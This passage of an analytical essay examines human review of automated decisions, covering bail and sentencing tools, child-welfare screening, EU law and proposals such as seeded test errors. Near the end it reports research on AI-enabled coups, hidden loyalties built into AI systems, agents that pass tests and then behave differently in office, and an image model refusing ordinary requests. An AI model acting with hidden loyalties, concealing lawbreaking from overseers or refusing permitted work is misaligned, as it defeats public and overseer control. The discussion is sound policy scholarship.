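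The tool did not produce the gains in public safety that its designers expected, and the judges' leniency towards young offenders may be part of the reason. But judges were harsher than the tool towards some of the people it rated safest. Stevenson and Doleac's simulation suggests that if judges had always followed the tool's advice to keep low-risk people out of prison, sentences would have been shorter and fewer people would have gone to prison, while reoffending would have risen slightly. The estimate of reoffending may be too low because it relies on the assumption that imprisoned people would have behaved like released people with the same score.

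Virginia's judges used their freedom to depart from the score both to spare young offenders and to punish Black offenders more. Making the score binding would have prevented both.

### Screening calls about children

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who answer calls about possible child abuse decide whether the county should investigate. A computer model gives them a risk score for each family. For a time, a technical fault made it show some wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga and colleagues used this fault to test whether the staff could notice the errors.

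Call screeners were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even where they needed a supervisor's approval to override it, as Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) note in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*. They did much better than participants in Sele and Chugunova's laboratory experiment, who changed the worst recommendations no more often than the rest. One likely reason is that the screeners had information of their own, such as a caller's description of a child, which might plainly contradict the score.

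Judged by whether the scores were correct, these overrides improved decisions. But the screeners were correcting scores that misrepresented the family's risk, not refusing outcomes they judged unjust, and they may have had no objection to the county's use of correct scores.

Cheng and colleagues compared decisions by the same office's staff with those the algorithm would have made alone. The algorithm would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the shares of Black and white children whom the county investigated. The staff reduced this gap to 9 points by considering each case as a whole.

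Human discretion therefore narrowed a racial gap in Allegheny County and widened one in Kentucky. Some Allegheny screeners may have thought the tool unfair to Black families and adjusted their decisions to compensate. Others may have noticed facts about individual families that the tool didn't take into account. A narrower gap also doesn't prove that the decisions were better, because equal rates don't help a child in danger whose case the office fails to investigate. To judge the decisions, one would need to know what happened to the children whom the algorithm would have flagged but the staff did not.

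### Prisons with few overrides

Staff in Catalonia's prisons override the RisCanvi tool in only 3.2% of cases, about a tenth of the rate in the Dane County trial. Seeing its assessment first may encourage them to agree, but they may also have reached the same conclusion in most cases without it, as apparently happened with the PSA in Dane County. To find out, the prison service could hide the assessment in a random sample of cases until staff had recorded their own.

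A low override rate can also miss disagreement at an earlier stage. Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people involved in pretrial decisions in eight parts of the United States and found that the officers who administer risk assessments can override them, as judges can. A judge may accept a recommendation because an officer has already altered it, and this will look like agreement with the tool. Ethnographic research in an American police department and a criminal court, cited by Lee and colleagues, likewise found that new tools tend to move discretion to less visible parts of an organisation.

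### Two scores for the same applicant

A recent field experiment comes closest to testing whether professionals carry a system's arbitrary errors into their own decisions. Lee and colleagues worked with a highly selective American university that received 19,545 applications in its main 2022 admissions round. The university gave its admissions officers a score from 1 to 10 for each applicant, based on how likely it would have been to admit a similar person in the past.

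The researchers trained two models in the same way, one on a single year of past applications and the other on two years, because giving some applicants worse scores on purpose would have been unethical. The models were about equally accurate overall but gave different scores to 73% of applicants. For each applicant, the officers saw the score from one model, chosen at random.

If the officers had relied heavily on the score, applicants who happened to get the higher of their two scores would have had a clear advantage. Their chance of admission was only 0.42 percentage points higher than that of applicants who got the lower one, a difference that could easily be luck. The advantage did not grow steadily with the gap between the two scores. It was also absent among the applicants with the best chance of getting in, those who received a 9 or 10 from at least one model.

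Lee and colleagues conclude that their data rule out an average effect of more than about one percentage point. Even an effect of that size would matter, because the university admitted only about 4% of the applicants whose scores differed, and one percentage point would raise their chance of admission by about a quarter. The experiment shows that officers did not mechanically follow the score, but they could still have given it some weight.

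The officers also weren't strictly overriding anything. The university never used the score as a cutoff and told them to treat it as a rough guide to which applications deserved attention. They also read essays and recommendation letters, which contributed little or nothing to the score. As Lee and colleagues point out, the officers may have ignored the score, or used it but ignored small differences. Neither is the same as checking the score for injustice. If both models had learned the same bias from the university's past decisions, comparing them would not have revealed it.

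### Removing the option to release

Overseers can disagree with a tool only as far as their institution allows. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses a risk tool to help its officers decide whether to detain people while their immigration cases proceed. In 2017 the agency removed the tool's ability to recommend release, although officers kept the formal power to release people.

Before the change, the tool could recommend releasing a low-risk person, but afterwards an officer had to depart from its advice to do so. If the person then disappeared, the file would show that the officer had acted without the tool's support. Albright's model predicts that this would make officers more cautious, just as Kentucky's lenient recommendation made judges less cautious.

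The New York Civil Liberties Union and the Bronx Defenders, who sued the agency in 2020, said its New York office had released about 47% of the people it rated low-risk between 2013 and mid-2017, and only about 3% over the next two years. The new administration had also adopted a stricter detention policy, so the change to the tool can't account for the whole drop. The change may have been one way the agency carried out that policy.

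An institution can thus get rid of refusals without reversing any or punishing anybody. If the tool never proposes release and officers give up overriding it, the override rate falls towards zero, and the agency can present this as evidence that its staff trust the system. The Department for Work and Pensions could do something similar to the caseworker handling the 15p carer's case. If his screen offered only repayment plans, he would have to find another way to record that she should pay nothing.

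Allegheny County's requirement that a supervisor approve overrides is a milder restraint. It slows an override and adds a second person's judgement, but a screener with a good reason can still get the override approved.

### Reasons for overriding

None of these studies directly recorded whether overseers thought an outcome unjust, so their reasons for overriding it can only be inferred. For many overrides, a motive other than objection to injustice fits better.

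Before Kentucky's law, judges demanded money from 69% of the defendants at low or moderate risk. The law lowered that share by about 15 percentage points, which means it changed roughly a fifth of those decisions. Judges had probably demanded money in those cases out of caution or habit, since a judge who thought release was wrong would have had little reason to change his mind when the legislature offered to share the blame. The remaining four-fifths are harder to classify. Some judges may have sincerely believed that release would be unfair to victims, but the differences between counties suggest that local custom and politics also played a large part.

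In the mid-Atlantic city, the less accurate judges were reacting to recent bad news and to facts that predicted little. The more accurate judges seem to have predicted better than the algorithm, and so to have corrected its errors when they overrode it. The screeners in Allegheny County also corrected errors when they rejected faulty scores.

That leaves two plausible groups of refusals, the leniency towards young offenders in Virginia and some of the decisions that narrowed the racial gap in Allegheny County. Virginia is the clearer case, and the law may help explain why it comes from sentencing. A sentencing judge can openly say that a young man deserves another chance, but a bail judge who may consider only risk has to describe the same feeling as a prediction. If that prediction turns out wrong, a researcher who later checks it will count it as a mistake.

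Refusals on grounds of justice therefore seem to be a minority of the overrides in these studies, though nobody has counted them. A court could start counting them by asking judges to record their own estimate of the defendant's risk before they decide. A judge who agreed with the tool about the risk but still rejected its recommendation would be objecting to something other than the prediction.

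## Conditions under which human review works

Human reviewers in the courts and agencies described in the previous section sometimes protected people from bad automated decisions and sometimes made things worse. Lawmakers often assume that reviewers will provide this protection. Changes to the reviewer's job might make it more reliable, but researchers have tested only some of them.

### What European law requires

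Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions "based solely on automated processing". The right has exceptions, including consent, but someone who has consented can still ask for human review and contest the decision.

The word "solely" left a way round the rule, because a bank could have an employee confirm every refusal a computer proposed and then argue that the employee had made the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made this harder in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving SCHUFA's assessment of her. The Court ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

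This ruling makes a score's influence on the lender legally important, but an agreement rate doesn't measure that influence. Judges in Dane County agreed with their risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time, but seeing the recommendations made little difference to their decisions. A lender might agree with a credit score less often than those judges agreed with their tool and still depend on it more.

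The EU's AI Act has more detailed rules for systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, the companies that build these systems must make it possible for people to oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article names automation bias as something overseers should remain aware of, but it doesn't set a minimum share of errors they must catch.

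These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them a few days before. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems used in certain sensitive areas and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists recruitment, credit and law enforcement among the sensitive areas, and adds that the dates are fixed, so companies should not expect another delay if technical standards are late. The duties will generally apply to a system already in use only if its design later changes significantly, although public authorities' systems have a separate rule.

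Organisations that use high-risk systems will also have specific obligations on staff competence and training, according to Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026). Neither the SCHUFA ruling nor the AI Act binds the British department that pays Carer's Allowance, but its caseworkers face the same practical difficulties.

### Green's survey of 41 policies

Many governments outside the EU have similar rules. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other documents. Twenty restrict fully automated decisions, 14 emphasise that staff keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human input. None of the seven defines "meaningful" precisely, but together they suggest that reviewers must be free to disagree with the system, understand how it works, and consider all the relevant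 information instead of relying on the system.

The numbers cover only the documents Green found, so they don't measure how common each approach is worldwide. Ten of the 41 documents concern American risk assessments in criminal justice and child welfare that he chose because they were controversial.

One of Green's two objections to these policies is that people cannot do what the policies expect of them. In London, for example, police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges disagree with their risk tools more readily, but often to detain people the tools would release. Green acknowledges that the call screeners in Allegheny County caught many of their tool's errors, but considers most of the evidence discouraging.

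Green also objects that promising human review makes it easier for governments to adopt bad systems and then blame junior staff for the results. Detroit's police wrongly arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system misidentified him. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the investigators should have been more thorough, but thinks the people who chose the system were more responsible.

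Green also criticises *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a commercial risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, as long as it did not determine the sentence. The court upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that he would have received the same one without the score. Green argues that there is no reason to use a score that may never change a sentence, and that if the score may change one, the court should have asked whether it was accurate and fair enough to do so.

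Green would make the agency justify the system before using it. The agency would have to explain in writing why an algorithm is appropriate and run experiments, first with members of the public and then with the professionals who would use the system, to show that staff can oversee it. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar procedure for surveillance technology, which city departments cannot use until the council has discussed their report in public and approved it.

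Green would forbid some uses outright and judge the rest by how trustworthy the algorithm is and how much discretion the decision needs. If the algorithm is untrustworthy and the decision needs a lot of discretion, people should decide alone. If the algorithm is trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion, the algorithm should handle most of the decision-making. In mixed cases, people should decide by default, and the agency should involve the algorithm only if tests show that it improves their decisions.

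A written justification would probably have exposed the averaging in Robodebt if officials had described it honestly. But the proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal problem, so this safeguard depends on the honesty of the people writing the justification. Publishing it would at least give outsiders a chance to notice what was missing.

The plan may be less help to the carer who earned 15p too much. Applying an earnings limit seems to need little discretion, and software can do it accurately. By Green's criteria, the department might be right to automate more of the process, and the carer would then lose the caseworker who might have objected. But her case could also suggest that the decision needs more discretion than it seems to.

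### What the reviewer is for

A reviewer may have some other purpose than catching errors. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, list nine jobs that lawmakers might want a person to do:

- correct the system's decisions
- take over or stop the process when the system breaks down
- give reasons for a decision
- protect the dignity of the person it affects
- take responsibility for it
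- represent human values, or prove that someone did something
- slow the process down
- preserve a human job
- connect the system to its users

Human reviewers can have different jobs, such as stopping unjust outcomes, taking the blame or slowing the process down, and these jobs need different people and different tests. An employee who is there to take the blame could do that job perfectly without ever stopping an unjust outcome. One who is there to slow the process down may make it less efficient on purpose.

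Crootof and colleagues further divide correction into fixing factual mistakes, countering bias and adapting a general rule to an unusual situation. The last is needed when, for example, a system estimates the risk of an operation on the assumption that the patient can have a blood transfusion, but she refuses transfusions for religious reasons. Her doctor should then adjust the estimate. Refusing an unjust outcome, such as a £2,000 debt for a £5 excess, is closest to this kind of correction.

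Lawmakers often add a person to an AI system without deciding which job they want that person to do. Crootof and colleagues call this the MABA-MABA trap, from "men are better at, machines are better at". Lawmakers notice that a system lacks something people are good at, such as understanding context, and assume that adding a person will supply it. But the person may be too slow to keep up with the system, or may have prejudices that make its decisions less consistent.

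### Whether poor review is better than none

One natural reply to Green is that even a poor reviewer will catch some harms, and Michigan's unemployment agency seems to be an example. Crootof and colleagues describe its fraud system, MiDAS, which accused people of fraud and sent questionnaires to mailboxes that people often didn't check. If people did not answer, it began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. According to a news report they cite, 93% of the fraud findings made without a human reviewer were wrong, compared with 44% of those made with one.

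The reviewed cases were probably stronger to begin with, in which case the reviewers account for only part of this large difference. Suppose instead that the two groups were alike, so that 930 of every 1,000 accusations sent to reviewers were false and 70 were true. If the reviewers confirmed all 70 true ones, and 44% of everything they confirmed was false, they confirmed 55 false accusations and rejected the other 875. They would then have caught 94% of the false accusations, far more than reviewers have caught in most studies. Even with a reviewer, almost half of the people found to have committed fraud had not committed it.

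Green argues that human review encourages governments to use bad systems, and the added harm could outweigh the harm that overseers prevent. In the opening section's illustration, overseers stopped about 17% of unjust outcomes. If their presence persuaded a department to run the system on 25% more claims, there would be about 4% more unjust outcomes than without review, because 1.25 × 0.83 is 1.04. This overstates the increase, because it assumes that officials would have handled the extra claims without any injustice. Green gives examples of agencies defending a system by pointing to human review, but he doesn't estimate how much more they use such systems as a result.

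Poor human review is probably better than none if an agency would use the AI system anyway, as long as the reviewers do not block too many just outcomes. It may be worse than none if the agency would otherwise have had to fix the system or give it up.

### Measures tested in experiments

**Judging first.** Recording a decision before seeing the recommendation keeps a reviewer from starting with the machine's answer and looking for reasons to agree. Green cites two experiments in which prompts of this kind improved people's use of an algorithm, but in the heart-sound trial the physicians who judged first did no better. Whether the method works may depend on how well reviewers can judge the case unaided.

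If caseworkers recorded what they thought a carer should repay before the software proposed a figure, the department could also count how often they abandoned their own judgment after seeing the software's figure.

**Seeded test errors.** Airport X-ray software sometimes adds a fake image of a weapon to the scan of a real bag. The images appear at unpredictable intervals, and screeners find out immediately whether they caught the weapon. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) suggests using the same idea for people who oversee automated decisions.

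Deliberately planting errors among the cases gives reviewers a reason to keep checking. A caseworker who handles 50 cases a day with a system that is wrong once in a thousand will meet a real error about every 20 working days. One planted error a day would make errors about 20 times as common. The department could also test about 250 times a year whether he notices an error, whereas it might never learn about the 12 or 13 real ones.

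EDPS cites research that found less automation bias among people who had experienced the system's failures during training. But EDPS gives no figures for how well planted errors work in X-ray screening, and planting them in benefits offices is only a proposal. The planted cases would also need an agreed right answer. A department could easily plant a claim with an overlooked expense, but it is unlikely to plant a correct debt and mark the caseworker down for charging it.

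**Instructions about errors and responsibility.** An employer can warn reviewers that the system makes mistakes, or stress that the decision is theirs. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) tested both instructions with 93 people who used an imperfect AI dashboard to choose applicants for two jobs. For each job, five of the ten applicants were more suitable than the rest. One group was warned about system errors, another was told that they were responsible for the decision, and a third got only general information.

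The warning led to somewhat more checking. For the first job, the warned group opened an average of 15 pages of detail about the applicants, compared with eight in the group given general information. For the second, the warned group spent about twice as long on the dashboard's deepest level, but still only 32 seconds. The people told about their responsibility felt more responsible but did not check significantly more.

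Neither instruction led to significantly better choices. All three groups picked between 4.1 and 4.5 of the five suitable applicants on average, so there was little room to improve. The warned group rated its own decisions more highly, which could be a drawback if an employer relies on reviewers' confidence. Kupfer and colleagues still conclude that warnings improve decisions, partly because people who checked more tended to choose better, but those people may have been more careful to begin with.

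This matters for the AI Act because Article 14 also relies on overseers' awareness. Even a specific warning may not be enough, since the European recruiters and bankers who were told that their AI discriminated followed it as often as those who used the fair AI.

**Explanations.** Explaining a recommendation can make it more convincing even when it is wrong, although explanations are meant to make errors easier to spot. EDPS describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients. They chose less accurately when they saw a wrong recommendation with a simple, easily understood explanation. Green cites other studies in which explanations did not help people use predictions, and one in which people found it harder to detect a model's errors when the model was more transparent.

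Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations can reduce overreliance on AI when the task is hard, the explanation is simple and people have something to gain from getting it right. A plausible reason is that people use an explanation if it makes checking easier than redoing the task. The parole experiment gave little reason to think that charts showing a system's bias, a more specialised kind of explanation, make people fairer.

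A plain statement of the facts may help a caseworker more than an account of how the software ranked the alert. If his screen showed that the carer had been 15p over the limit each week and less than £5 over in total, he could check this against her payslips. He would also see why someone might object to charging her £2,000.

### Measures supported by records and cases

A reviewer who sees only what the system saw has little basis for disagreeing with it. Swiss participants who tried to improve predictions based on short student profiles made them slightly worse, while Allegheny's call screeners, who had heard the callers, overrode many faulty scores. The more accurate bail judges also seem to have used information that their algorithm lacked.

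These comparisons support giving reviewers more information, but the people and tasks also differed in other ways. Extra information can also mislead reviewers, as when the less accurate judges detained people for having an out-of-state address. Reviewers may also give it too little weight. Green cites experiments in which seeing a risk score made judges, law students and members of the public pay more attention to risk and less to other factors.

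**Time per case.** More time should help reviewers only if they have something useful to do with it. EDPS cites aviation research suggesting that automation bias is worse under time pressure. It also says that many doctors who used IBM's Watson for Oncology, which sometimes recommended unsafe cancer treatments, lacked the time to question its advice. In Kupfer and colleagues' experiment, people who spent longer on the details tended to choose better applicants, but time was not randomly assigned, so it may not have caused the better choices.

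In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Faas, Kerstan and colleagues gave four small groups of experts 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 exam answers, or about 15 seconds for each. Participants often tried to check everything and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about concentrating on borderline grades or on the kinds of answer the AI marked badly. The researchers recorded these impressions but did not record how many errors the participants caught.

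A benefits office could likewise give caseworkers more time for debts that are very large compared with the excess earnings. The software currently ranks alerts without factoring in how far a carer's pay exceeded the limit, so it cannot pick out these cases.

**Real authority.** Reviewers sometimes have formal power to override a system but can't use it in practice. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers could change the result, but the European Data Protection Supervisor reports that they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or banned changes because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities.

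In 2020 the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise British school-leavers' grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

These cases show that review can fail when reviewers lack real authority, but not that having authority is enough to make it succeed. As Green points out, most judges who use risk scores are already free to ignore them, and Kentucky's judges mainly used that freedom to require money bail. Authority lets reviewers override the system, which improves decisions only when their judgement is better than the system's.

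Reviewers need authority to act on the kind of objection they have. A caseworker may have full authority to correct the record of a carer's earnings but none to reduce a debt that is accurately calculated but disproportionate.

**Protection from reprisal.** EDPS argues that reviewers will use their authority only if they don't fear the consequences. They may worry especially about overriding a recommendation that turns out to have been right. EDPS advises organisations to investigate the causes of a failure, including the system's design and the number of alerts, before blaming the person on duty.

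Robodebt staff said they feared repercussions, but nobody has run an experiment comparing officials who are protected from repercussions with officials who are not. The closest evidence is from Kentucky, where judges released more people once the legislature had recommended it and could share the blame. The judges might have had other reasons, though, and the law protected them only for following a recommendation. Protecting officials who depart from a recommendation is riskier for the organisation, because it would also protect those who override the system out of prejudice. A department could reduce this risk by protecting staff from punishment for honest mistakes while reviewing their decisions for patterns of favouritism.

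**Appeal by the affected person.** A person can appeal even if the first reviewer noticed nothing wrong. The person affected usually knows facts that the system lacks, such as what she spent on a uniform, and has a strong reason to mention them. Twelve of the laws and bills in Green's survey give people a right to human review after an automated decision.

Green objects that this relies on people whom the decision has already harmed, many of whom do not know about the right or can't afford to use it. Michigan's unanswered questionnaires are an example. In Northern Ireland, most requests to waive Universal Credit overpayments succeed, but very few people make one. If a department contacted everyone whose debt seemed disproportionate, more of them might request a waiver, though the success rate would probably fall as weaker cases came in.

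An appeal is also much better at correcting mistakes than at changing a harsh result. If the caseworker applied the earnings limit correctly, a tribunal that does the same will calculate the same debt.

### Proposals without a direct test

**A second reviewer.** The EDPS recommends that two people consider important decisions, either one after the other or separately without seeing each other's answers. Once its high-risk duties apply, the AI Act will require two people to confirm the results of some systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features.

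The effect of adding a second reviewer depends on what happens when the two disagree. Suppose each reviewer refuses 60% of unjust outcomes and 5% of just ones, and their mistakes are unrelated. If one refusal is enough to block an outcome, the pair stop 84% of unjust outcomes but also block almost 10% of just ones. If both must refuse, they block only 0.25% of just outcomes but stop only 36% of unjust ones. Requiring a supervisor to approve every override is a version of the second rule.

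In practice, two reviewers' mistakes are rarely independent, particularly if both see the same recommendation. Parasuraman and Manzey found automation bias in teams as well as individuals. A colleague could still make it easier for a reviewer to act on an objection. Faas and colleagues' participants wanted to discuss their work with other overseers, and Milgram's volunteers were much more willing to stop when others refused to continue.

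**Audits cover agreement as well as overrides.** Many organisations would notice if an employee overrode the system too often, but fewer would check whether he agreed with it too easily. An external audit of Viogén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. To find out whether police were right to do so, auditors would have to re-examine a sample of those cases, as well as the 5% in which officers disagreed.

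Checking only the overrides also gives employees a reason to agree. Suppose a department audits every cancelled debt but only one in a hundred confirmed ones, and the penalty for a mistake is the same. A wrong cancellation is then 100 times as likely to be penalized as a wrong confirmation. An employee who only wants to avoid blame should cancel a debt only when he is more than 99% sure that it is unjust. If the department audited the same share of both, he would need to be only more than 50% sure.

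Auditors should also look at the direction of overrides. Green suggests checking them for racial disparities, which would help to distinguish principled leniency from favouritism. EDPS adds that a sample should include different groups of people and more of the high-risk cases. It also warns that audits come after the decision, when the person may already have been harmed, and that they do not help people whose cases are not selected. Neither source reports testing whether auditing both kinds of decision makes reviewers more willing to object.

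### What would change for the caseworker

For the caseworker and the carer who was 15p over the limit, the measures would affect the four steps of a refusal (notice, judge, act and stand) as follows:

| Measure | Step | What would change |
|---|---|---|
| Judging first | Judge | He writes down what she should repay before seeing the proposed debt |
| Seeded errors | Notice | Planted cases keep him looking for missed expenses |
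| Warning about errors | Notice | He may open her payslips more often |
| Explanation | Notice | His screen shows the total excess beside the debt |
| More information | Notice and judge | He can phone her or see her Universal Credit record |
| More time | Notice and judge | He can look into a £2,000 debt properly |
| Real authority | Act | He may reduce a debt that is out of proportion |
| Protection from reprisal | Act | An honest mistake will not harm his career |
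| Second reviewer | Act and stand | A colleague may support his objection or block it |
| Audits in both directions | Act | He may have to justify charging her as well as sparing her |
| Appeal | A new start | Another official considers her case even if he noticed nothing |

Most of the experiments test whether reviewers notice unjust outcomes and recognise them as unjust, while the evidence on whether they act comes mainly from records and cases. This is a serious gap, because in the opening illustration reviewers acted on half of their objections and 70% of their refusals stood. They would therefore stop only 35% of unjust outcomes even if they recognised every one.

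Most of these measures may not help the 15p carer. Planted errors, warnings and extra time would help the caseworker find a mistake, but on the facts Sayce gives, there may not be one. If the caseworker had no authority to reduce a correct debt, the carer's main hope of formal relief would be a waiver, which the department very rarely grants.

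## Whether overseers should have the power to refuse

The Department for Work and Pensions could let its caseworkers cancel a correct debt because they think it unjust. The closest option now is a waiver, which the department seldom grants. Hardly anyone objects to caseworkers correcting mistakes, but people disagree about whether they should also be able to set aside the result of a rule they have applied correctly.

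### Rules that misfire

People who write a rule cannot foresee every case it will cover, so they cannot exempt in advance everyone who breaks it without doing anything blameworthy. Hreno (2013), in *Jury Nullification and the Bad Faith Juror*, quotes a passage from the *Dougherty* case that defends nullification on this ground.

Parliament can improve the earnings limit, and the planned taper should remove its cliff edge. But any rule with a threshold will exclude some people who narrowly miss it. Under the 35-hour care requirement, for example, someone who provides 34 hours of care gets nothing.

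Automated systems may make this worse. Solove and Matsumi argue in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* that data record what people did but not why, and that decisions about people need emotion and moral judgement, which machines lack. This accurately describes software that compares payroll data with a limit, but it is a weaker objection to a language model that can read a carer's letter and discuss whether the debt is fair.

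The case for mercy doesn't depend on what machines can understand. Someone shows mercy when they could rightly impose a burden and choose not to. If software automatically cancelled every debt that came from less than £5 of excess earnings, the carer who earned 15p too much would benefit from a new rule rather than mercy. That rule would have its own threshold, and someone would still have to decide whether to cancel the debt of a carer who earned £5.01 too much.

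According to Hreno, advocates of nullification also claim that it lets juries bring the community's standards into the law and protect people from an oppressive government. These arguments apply less well to a caseworker, who isn't a cross-section of the community and works for the government he would be resisting.

### Policies that need many hands

An unjust policy usually needs many people to carry it out, and some of them may refuse. Northern juries made the Fugitive Slave Act harder to enforce by acquitting people who had broken it.

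*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers what happens when AI can replace soldiers and officials. Someone who wants to seize power illegally needs soldiers to use force and officials to run the state. They can refuse, and a leader who expects them to refuse may never try. If AI systems loyal to him can do the same work, he no longer needs the consent of soldiers and officials, so a very small group could take over a country. The paper also warns that someone could build hidden loyalties into systems that a government believes it controls.

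*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument about presidents who want to become dictators. It adds that ordinary workers can make a coup less profitable by resisting it, as long as the economy depends on them.

Refusal is a stronger check when more people refuse and the leader cannot easily replace them. If 50 out of 1,000 officials refuse an order, the other 950 can probably carry it out unless the 50 have rare skills. Past cases give mixed evidence that human officials provide this check. Robodebt did not require an official to agree that a particular person owed money, which fits the argument that automation removes a chance to refuse. But the CAF 11 fraud investigation went ahead even though Dutch officials ran it themselves. Neither case shows how many bad policies leaders never attempted because they expected their staff to resist.

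The power to refuse can also slow down good policies. Kentucky's judges, for example, often kept demanding money bail after the legislature had recommended release without it.

The argument also doesn't necessarily support giving anyone a formal power to refuse. Soldiers who won't fire on a crowd can stop a massacre without permission to refuse, because the leader can't carry it out without them. Conversely, a benefits department could let caseworkers cancel any debt they saw, but have software handle 99% of debts without showing them to anyone. The caseworkers would have the power to refuse, but the department would hardly need their cooperation.

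### AI systems that refuse unlawful orders

O'Keefe and colleagues propose that AI agents should themselves refuse to break the law, at least in high-stakes government work. An agent would serve the person instructing it, but only within legal limits. They call an agent without such limits an "AI henchman".

Part of their reason is that the law restrains human officials through fear of punishment, and an AI agent may not have that fear. In their example, a prisoner will lose his sight without daily medicine. The warden, angry about a disrespectful remark, forges a doctor's note to stop the treatment. The prisoner can sue a human warden, and the state will probably cover the damages. If an AI warden deceived the staff in the same way, the prisoner could not sue it, because it isn't a legal person. The staff would have a defence because they didn't know the note was forged, and in some states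 he couldn't sue the state either.

Keeping AI agents out of government would avoid the problem. O'Keefe and colleagues don't rule this out, but they think it would sacrifice real improvements in public services and leave a country behind its competitors. Governments may also need trusted AI systems to monitor untrusted ones. O'Keefe and colleagues would prefer to test agents before deployment and keep those that don't reliably follow the law out of sensitive roles. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) stress in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* that agents must obey the law even when someone instructs them not to.

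It is uncertain whether developers can build such agents. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) examines the proposal's technical limits and its central legal idea of giving AI agents legal duties without the full rights of a person. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that current training methods often fail and that a capable agent might hide its lawbreaking. An agent that passed the tests could therefore behave differently in office.

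Even a perfectly law-abiding agent would charge the 15p carer, because her debt is lawful. In the 1850s it would have enforced the Fugitive Slave Act. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that the law permits many immoral acts and sometimes requires them. They still prefer the law to a developer's own ethics as a constraint on AI. Laws in a democracy have more legitimacy than the views of a few companies' employees, and courts can settle disputes about what those laws mean.

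In early 2024, Google's Gemini depicted German soldiers of 1943 as racially diverse and refused to generate pictures of white couples. Google had been trying to show a wider range of people. The episode increased concern that developers were building their own politics into AI. Critics of human refusal make much the same complaint about officials who put their own values above the law.

A law-abiding agent would be a stronger check on a ruler who breaks the law than on one who can change it. A president who controlled the legislature could make an order lawful before giving it. But passing a law takes time and usually happens in public, which would give opponents a chance to organise.

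The agent would also have to work out what the law requires. In Robodebt, official opinion on whether the system was lawful changed more than once. An agent that relied on its own reading might have refused from the start, while one that deferred to the Ombudsman might have resumed work in 2017. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether an agent should use its own judgement or predict what a court would decide. A court's decision is especially hard to predict when the question is unlikely to reach court.

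They also worry about giving judges too much power, since a single ruling could change how every law-following agent behaves. Human officials would respond less uniformly, which makes good rulings harder to carry out but limits the harm from bad ones. Some disobedience may be necessary for the law to develop. More than forty scholars discussed the proposal at a workshop in August 2025. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarises their ideas without trying to present a consensus.

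### Refusals that serve prejudice

In 1955 an all-white jury in Mississippi acquitted two white men, Roy Bryant and J. W. Milam, of murdering Emmett Till, a Black 14-year-old. The defense had argued that the body might not be Till's, so the jurors could say they had doubted the evidence. Bryant and Milam later admitted the killing in a magazine interview, when the state could no longer try them for the murder. The jurors had the same legal protection as the juries that freed abolitionists.

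Opponents of a power to refuse can argue that it protects whatever the decision-maker values. It can also harm people other than the one it spares. Acquittals in Mississippi may have been merciful to the defendants, but they denied Black people the law's protection against murder.

Overseers with the power to refuse can also treat similar people differently, even when none of them is prejudiced. Suppose ten caseworkers each handle ten carers who each owe £2,000, and three of the caseworkers think the debts unjust and cancel them. Thirty carers pay nothing and 70 pay in full, depending only on which caseworker handled their case. The law professor Cass Sunstein, whose views Solove and Matsumi dispute, calls such unwanted variation "noise" and argues that algorithms can remove it.

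A defender of refusal can reply that charging all 100 carers would achieve equality only by treating 30 of them worse. This is a good reply if the debts are unjust and the caseworkers spare people more or less at random, but it fails if they spare people like themselves. It is also weaker for decisions about something scarce, such as a job, because a recruiter who accepts a candidate the system rejected has to turn down another.

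The democratic objection is that Parliament set the earnings limit, and voters can replace MPs but not caseworkers. Officials who quietly spare the most sympathetic claimants may also delay reform, because ministers then hear fewer complaints about the rule. But Parliament can authorise officials to make exceptions. A caseworker who used that power would be applying the law Parliament made, though he might still treat claimants unequally.

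Hreno raises a different problem, which is the effect of telling people that they have the power. A juror who learns that he may disregard the judge on the law may wonder what else he can disregard. He might hold a defendant's silence against her, or consider evidence that the judge told him to ignore. Nullification itself can only produce acquittals, but telling jurors about it could lead to wrongful convictions. This would help explain why Horowitz's mock juries became harsher towards the drunk driver when they heard an explicit instruction.

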